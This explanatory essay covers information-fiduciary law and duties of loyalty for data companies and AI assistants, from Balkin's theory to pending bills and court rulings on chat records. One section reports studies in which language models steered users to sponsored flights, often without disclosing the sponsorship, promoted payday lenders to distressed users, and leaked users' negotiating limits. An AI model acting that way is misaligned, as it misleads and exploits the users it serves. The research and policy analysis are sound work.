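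Richards and Hartzog observe that loyalty can mean two things. A lawyer must generally follow her client's instructions, even bad ones, but a trustee managing a teenage orphan's money can refuse to buy him a sports car and pay for his education instead. They think internet users are more like the orphan, because most can't supervise what a company does with their data. A company would therefore have to act in users' best interests, but only to the extent that they had exposed themselves to it. A map application, for example, would have to give honest directions but wouldn't be responsible for whether the trip was a good idea.

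"Best interests" is still vague, and users' interests differ. In a later article, described in The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, Richards and Hartzog reply that companies would consider the interests of a reasonable user, not those of each individual. Four narrower rules would supplement the general duty. Companies could not personalize their services in ways that discriminate against vulnerable groups, or design them to exploit people's weaknesses. They would also have to keep governments and other outsiders away from users' data and stop harmful content from going viral. The last rule, like Godwin's ban on misleading content, regulates speech more than data. Richards, Hartzog and Francis have since drafted a model statute, in *A Concrete Proposal For Data Loyalty*, that combines a broad duty with specific ones.

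Existing law can already punish some of the conduct that a duty of loyalty would forbid. EFF gives the example of a social network that asks a user for her phone number so that it can text her a login code, then uses the number to target ads at her. This is plainly disloyal, because she gave the number for her own protection and the company used it to make money in a way she didn't expect. Twitter did this to its users for years and paid a $150 million penalty in 2022. The government didn't need a duty of loyalty to penalize Twitter, because the company had misled people about why it wanted their numbers.

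Suppose instead that the sign-up page clearly says the company will use the number for both login codes and ads. The company is then no longer deceiving users. Ariel Dobkin's 2018 law review article on information fiduciaries emphasized users' expectations, as Balkin does, and on that approach a clear notice might make the ads acceptable. Users could not waive Richards and Hartzog's duty, so under it notice would not be enough. The company would argue that ads pay for a free service. The user could answer that it can show her ads without her phone number, which seems right.

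It is less clear whether a duty of loyalty would forbid the company from using the phone number to find fake accounts. That use protects the user, but it also makes the company's audience more valuable to advertisers. Richards and Hartzog would let lawmakers presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise, which would help with the use of the phone number for ads. For practices that benefit both the user and the company, a judge or regulator would still have to decide how much benefit to the company is too much.

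### What lawmakers did

In December 2018, a month after Godwin's Slate article, Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act with 14 other Democrats. Balkin's influence on the bill was obvious, but Schatz avoided the word "fiduciary" because it had too many extraneous legal connotations, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want Internet Companies to Be Liable for Data Loss*. The bill would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality and have the FTC write detailed rules and seek fines. Schatz saw it as a complement to other privacy bills. He also thought companies would negotiate because they feared a growing number of state laws.

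The bill's duty of loyalty was narrower than Richards and Hartzog's. It would forbid a company to benefit from data at a user's expense only if the use would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be both unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. It might not forbid a company to target ads using a phone number that a user gave for security, since this costs the user no money and many people would find it more annoying than offensive.

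Schatz has reintroduced the bill several times. According to Congress Docket, the latest version, S. 3570, covers any online business that collects identifying data, even incidentally. Schatz introduced it on December 18, 2025, with ten Democrats and two independents, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570* (2025) lists no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

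No US law in force appears to impose a general duty of loyalty to the people whose data a company holds. Wilson and Reid's *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries* explains that Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, and that states with their own laws mostly give consumers a set of rights and businesses a set of obligations. Colorado's law lists seven duties, including a duty of care but not a duty of loyalty.

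In April 2026 House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act, a bill that would create national privacy rights and override state laws (Bloomberg Government, *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*, 2026). According to Mayer Brown (2026), the bill would let a company use personal data for a secondary purpose without consent if the use was "reasonably necessary or compatible with a disclosed purpose." This rule relies on disclosure, which Balkin, Richards and Hartzog all consider inadequate.

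India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the term "data fiduciary" without imposing a general duty of loyalty. The term covers any organization that decides why and how to process personal data. European law calls such an organization a "controller" and imposes similar obligations. A data fiduciary needs consent or another lawful ground to process data, and it must keep the data secure, report breaches and delete what it no longer needs. No general rule stops it from using an adult's data for its own gain against her interests. The Act comes closest to a duty of loyalty in its rules for children, which prohibit processing likely to harm a child's well-being and ban advertising targeted at children. A government committee's 2018 draft would have required anyone processing personal data to do so fairly and reasonably, but the enacted law omits that general duty. Most of the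 Act's obligations take effect only in May 2027.

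## Fiduciary duties for AI assistants and the companies behind them

Balkin applied his theory to artificial intelligence several years before ChatGPT. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), he used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, as an example. Alexa records what people ask it and sends the recordings to Amazon's servers, so someone who talks to the device at home is talking to a corporation. Balkin compared such devices to the valets of English country houses, who saw everything their employers did and had to keep quiet about it. A household has to trust its device, but the company behind it collects the data and makes the decisions, so Balkin concluded that the company should be the information fiduciary.

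Some of the more recent proposals follow Balkin and put the duty on the provider, the company that runs an AI assistant and holds the data it collects. Others try to design loyalty into the assistant itself.

### Duties of the provider

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that providers take on fiduciary duties by how they design their products. A company that builds an assistant for advice or companionship presents it as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. Lange thinks this amounts to a commitment, which binds the company even if it denies making one in its terms of service. The same duties can arise with a general-purpose assistant once someone has used it for months and told it a lot about herself. If one company trains the model and another deploys it, each owes duties for the decisions it controls.

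Lange's proposal covers fewer companies than Balkin's, but its requirements are stricter. He leaves out digital platforms in general, partly because of Khan and Pozen's objections. A financial adviser can separate her commission from her advice, but a provider that trains its assistant to keep people talking has built the conflict of interest into the product. If the provider can't prevent its interest in longer conversations from shaping the assistant's responses, Lange thinks it must stop training the assistant that way.

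In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give a more practical reason for putting the duty on companies. Software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment, so nobody could enforce a duty against it. They also doubt that courts would impose the duty on companies without a new statute or regulation.

None of this protects people who don't use the assistant. Balkin proposed a separate remedy for them, which he called "algorithmic nuisance." Suppose an employer buys scores to screen job applicants, and the scores rule out many people who could do the job. The employer still fills its vacancies, so the scores work well enough for it. But if lenders, landlords and other employers buy the same scores, the same people may lose one opportunity after another. They never entrusted anything to the company that scored them, so Balkin didn't consider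 it their fiduciary. He compared it to a factory polluting a river, and he would hold companies responsible for the harm their automated judgments do to others. He thought the First Amendment would allow such rules, because they would target discrimination and manipulation.

Godwin wanted companies to treat non-users the same as users, which would sometimes lead to a different result from algorithmic nuisance. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to comfort a friend who has cancer, and names the friend. Under Godwin's approach, the provider would breach a duty of confidentiality to the friend if it sold the diagnosis to an insurer. Algorithmic nuisance fits this case poorly because it concerns the cumulative effect of many automated judgments, and this is a single disclosure. Godwin's approach would protect the friend better, as would the bargain over legal immunity that Balkin proposed in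 2020.

### Designing a loyal assistant

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) take the other approach, which begins with the product. In *AI loyalty*, they call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts users' interests first. They want developers to consider loyalty alongside fairness and privacy when designing a system, and discuss ways to encourage this, from market forces to strong regulation.

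Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, offer a procedure for designing such a system or auditing an existing one. It has six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example such as an assistant that books travel:

1. Establish the context. The designer works out what the service is for, what roles people have in it and which rules apply. In travel booking, the roles include the traveler, the booking agent and the airline.
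2. Identify the principals, the people whose interests the assistant must serve, and rank them if there is more than one kind. Here the traveler is a principal and the airline is not.
3. Assess the principals' interests. Past behavior is weak evidence, because people often want a fiduciary precisely when they can't look after themselves. A traveler who always picks the first result may just be tired. Designers can also ask people what they prefer, measure their well-being, or use a legal standard of what a reasonable person would want.
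4. Combine the interests of different principals, and decide whose prevail in a conflict. A couple traveling together may disagree about whether a cheap fare is worth a 5 a.m. departure.
5. Check for loyalty. The assistant should actually pursue the interests identified in the earlier steps, and it should obey any more specific rules, such as a ban on conflicts of interest.
6. Check for care. The assistant should be as prudent as this kind of work requires. One that books a connection with a 20-minute layover could be perfectly loyal and still careless.

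The second step, choosing the principals, matters most. A provider that named the airlines as its principals could follow the other steps carefully and still end up with an assistant that overcharges travelers. Benthall and Shekman therefore say that this choice must come from the legal and social context and can't be purely technical. They define a fiduciary AI as one that upholds duties its operator already owes, so a company can use their procedure to fulfill a duty, but the procedure doesn't create one. They also warn that following it is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law.

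Designing for loyalty thus depends on a legal duty, but enforcing that duty depends on technical work, because regulators need some way to detect disloyalty. Stanford and Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* project is developing frameworks and test environments for assistants that act in users' interests. As part of the project, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants to connect existing technical standards to definitions of care and loyalty, and *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) sets out a legal framework for evaluating assistants.

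Consumer Reports has also published a standard for AI financial products that includes a duty of loyalty. Like the code Godwin wanted, this standard comes from outside any single company, but Consumer Reports can't make companies follow it.

### Two fares

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find her a flight and mentions that she must travel by Friday. The assistant finds two equally good flights, one for $420 and another for $510 that earns the assistant's provider a $40 commission.

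The duty of loyalty forbids the provider from letting the commission steer the user to the $510 seat, which would cost her an extra $90 to earn the provider $40. It also forbids subtler ways of doing this, such as leaving out the $420 fare or describing the $510 flight more warmly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant picks a $450 price over a $425 one because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty under existing law.

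Genasci Smith and colleagues would require the provider to disclose the commission, but they don't think disclosure is enough. A user who learns about the $40 still can't judge the recommendation if she never sees the fare the assistant passed over.

Now suppose the $510 flight is better for the user because the cheaper one has a nine-hour layover. The assistant may then recommend it. But on Lange's account, the provider would still breach its duty if the commission influenced the recommendation, even if the user was delighted with her flight. He compares this to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits, which breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds.

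The duty of confidentiality covers the user's deadline. The airline needs to know which day she is flying, but not that she has no alternative. If the assistant reveals that she has none, the airline has less reason to offer her a discount and may charge her more.

The duty of loyalty limits how the provider can use her deadline, even if it never tells anyone. If the assistant tried to hurry her into the $510 fare by warning that seats before Friday were selling fast, the provider would be using the deadline against her.

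### What models do when interests conflict

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models a very similar choice. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged, but did not require, it to favor a few randomly chosen sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one from another airline. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

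Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.

On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose requests suggested they were well off (64 percent of the time) than to users who seemed poor (49 percent). This is a misuse of personal information as well as a bad recommendation. A loyal travel agent wouldn't sell a client a more expensive ticket because something the client said suggested she could afford it.

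When the models favored the sponsors, they did so because of the site's instructions. The experiment shows how easily a company can get an assistant to act against its users' interests with a mild suggestion, which is a good argument for putting the duty on whoever writes the instructions. Training clearly matters too, since some models followed the suggestion much less often than others.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten newer models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models. The sponsored fares were $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700. The ten newer models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average. When a user asked to book the cheaper airline by name, these models brought up the sponsored alternative 42 percent of the time, and in 72 percent of those cases they didn't clearly disclose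 the sponsorship. Exact percentages in such tests are easily distorted by the setup. Maier and colleagues at first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7 percent because they had given the grading model too little room to respond.

They also found that users could easily defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the ten models' rate of sponsored recommendations to 1 percent. The models could evidently serve users who knew what to ask for, but fiduciary duties exist mainly to protect people who don't. The researchers didn't expect price comparison to help with harmful products. In another test, a company told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. Zittrain had used payday loans as his example of advertising that a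 fiduciary duty should rule out.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested confidentiality as well as loyalty by having assistants negotiate over things like refunds, bills and deposits. The 1,764 scenarios combine 252 situations with seven tactics used by the other side. Across all the models, 48 percent of the agreements breached at least one duty to the user, with rates for individual models ranging from 18 to 96 percent. Simple rule-based programs completed 92 percent of the scenarios faithfully, so the task was feasible.

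One sentence revealing the user's limit eliminated everything the assistant could have gained by negotiating. The traveler would be in the same position if the airline learned about Friday. However, Liu's simulated opponents follow a fixed formula, and real ones may not exploit every slip.

Providers can probably reduce such leaks. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that training assistants against an adversary did more to protect users' information than general ability and existing safety training did. This protection, which the paper calls loyalty, is closer to what Balkin calls confidentiality.

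### When an assistant serves several people

The hardest objection to loyal assistants is that an assistant may serve several people whose interests conflict. Suppose one user would sell a car for as little as $9,000, another would pay up to $10,000 for it, and both have told this to assistants from the same provider. Loyalty to the buyer seems to require using everything the provider knows to get the price down, but confidentiality toward the seller forbids using the seller's minimum. A lawyer would normally refuse to represent both sides, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users can't avoid serving both.

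Benthall and Shekman draw on the law of trusts, under which a trustee with several beneficiaries owes them a duty of impartiality. She doesn't have to treat them equally, but she can't let favoritism or her own interests decide between them. This works well if two travelers want the last $420 seat, because the provider can give it to whoever asked first but can't sell priority.

Impartiality is less helpful in the car sale, because the buyer and the seller each want an advocate. The provider could instead keep the two assistants' information separate, as banks do when different departments advise rival clients, and let each assistant bargain using only what its own user has told it. If the provider also earned the same amount whatever the price, each user would have a reasonably loyal assistant, though not one as loyal as someone who worked for them alone.

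Genasci Smith and colleagues reply with a narrower duty, which a company would owe only when an assistant acts on a user's behalf, and only within the task the user has delegated. They add that health care and finance companies already manage duties to patients or clients alongside duties to shareholders. That is a good answer to Khan and Pozen's worry about divided loyalty, but it doesn't help much when two users want opposite things. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

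### A draft bill in Congress

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August 2026. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would list those that met basic privacy and security standards. The bill would prohibit assistants from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user," which seems to cover steering the traveler to the $510 seat.

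Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a fuller duty, starting with fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships, avoid steering users, and get informed consent to use data for anything except carrying out the user's instructions. They would also need the user's approval before an assistant took certain high-stakes actions.

The brief doesn't rely on users to enforce these duties through lawsuits, because they can't see most breaches and usually lose little from each one, and few people would sue over $90. It would therefore also require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Reporting should work better for accidents than for deliberate steering, which a provider has little reason to report.

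### Chat records in court

People now tell AI assistants things they might once have told only a lawyer or doctor, and courts have begun to decide who can see the records. Recent cases suggest that the privilege Godwin proposed for user data would be more useful than standing to defend users in court, but only if lawmakers design it carefully.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered whether attorney-client privilege protected a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defense after learning that he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner argued that the documents were privileged because he had made them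 in order to talk to his lawyers.

Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's conversations with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on them and to disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, called the ruling flawed and warned that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide.

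A fiduciary duty would weaken one of Rakoff's reasons. He remarked from the bench that the AI "had no obligation of confidentiality" (The Next Web, 2026). If the law imposed that obligation on Anthropic, a privacy policy could not remove it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the decision left open whether a different provider's policy would change the analysis.

His other reasons would be harder to overcome. He quoted an article arguing that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship," such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline. Godwin's plan would supply the fiduciary duties, but he opposed licensing. A legislature would probably have to create the privilege, as it would for social networks.

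It would also matter who held the privilege. The government took the documents from Heppner's home under a search warrant, and the opinion mentions no request to Anthropic, so giving the company standing to defend its users would not have helped him. A privilege could have helped only if it belonged to Heppner and covered his own copies. Even then, a search warrant may not count as the "routine" disclosure that Godwin had in mind.

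A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which a litigant without a lawyer had used ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes the decision as protecting work product made with AI. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the litigant in *Warner* had to prepare her own case. This dispute, too, was between the litigant and her opponent, not between a court and the provider.

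In their copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times and other publishers sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that handing them all over would invade its users' privacy. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to produce them. The judge reasoned, in a passage Rakoff later quoted, that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI and that OpenAI keeps in the normal course of business.

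OpenAI was the defendant, so it could object without Godwin's kind of standing. It lost because the court gave its users' privacy little weight, and a legal duty of confidentiality might have led the court to give it more. OpenAI also had its own reasons to keep evidence from the publishers suing it, so its resistance doesn't show that it would fight as hard when only its users had something to lose.
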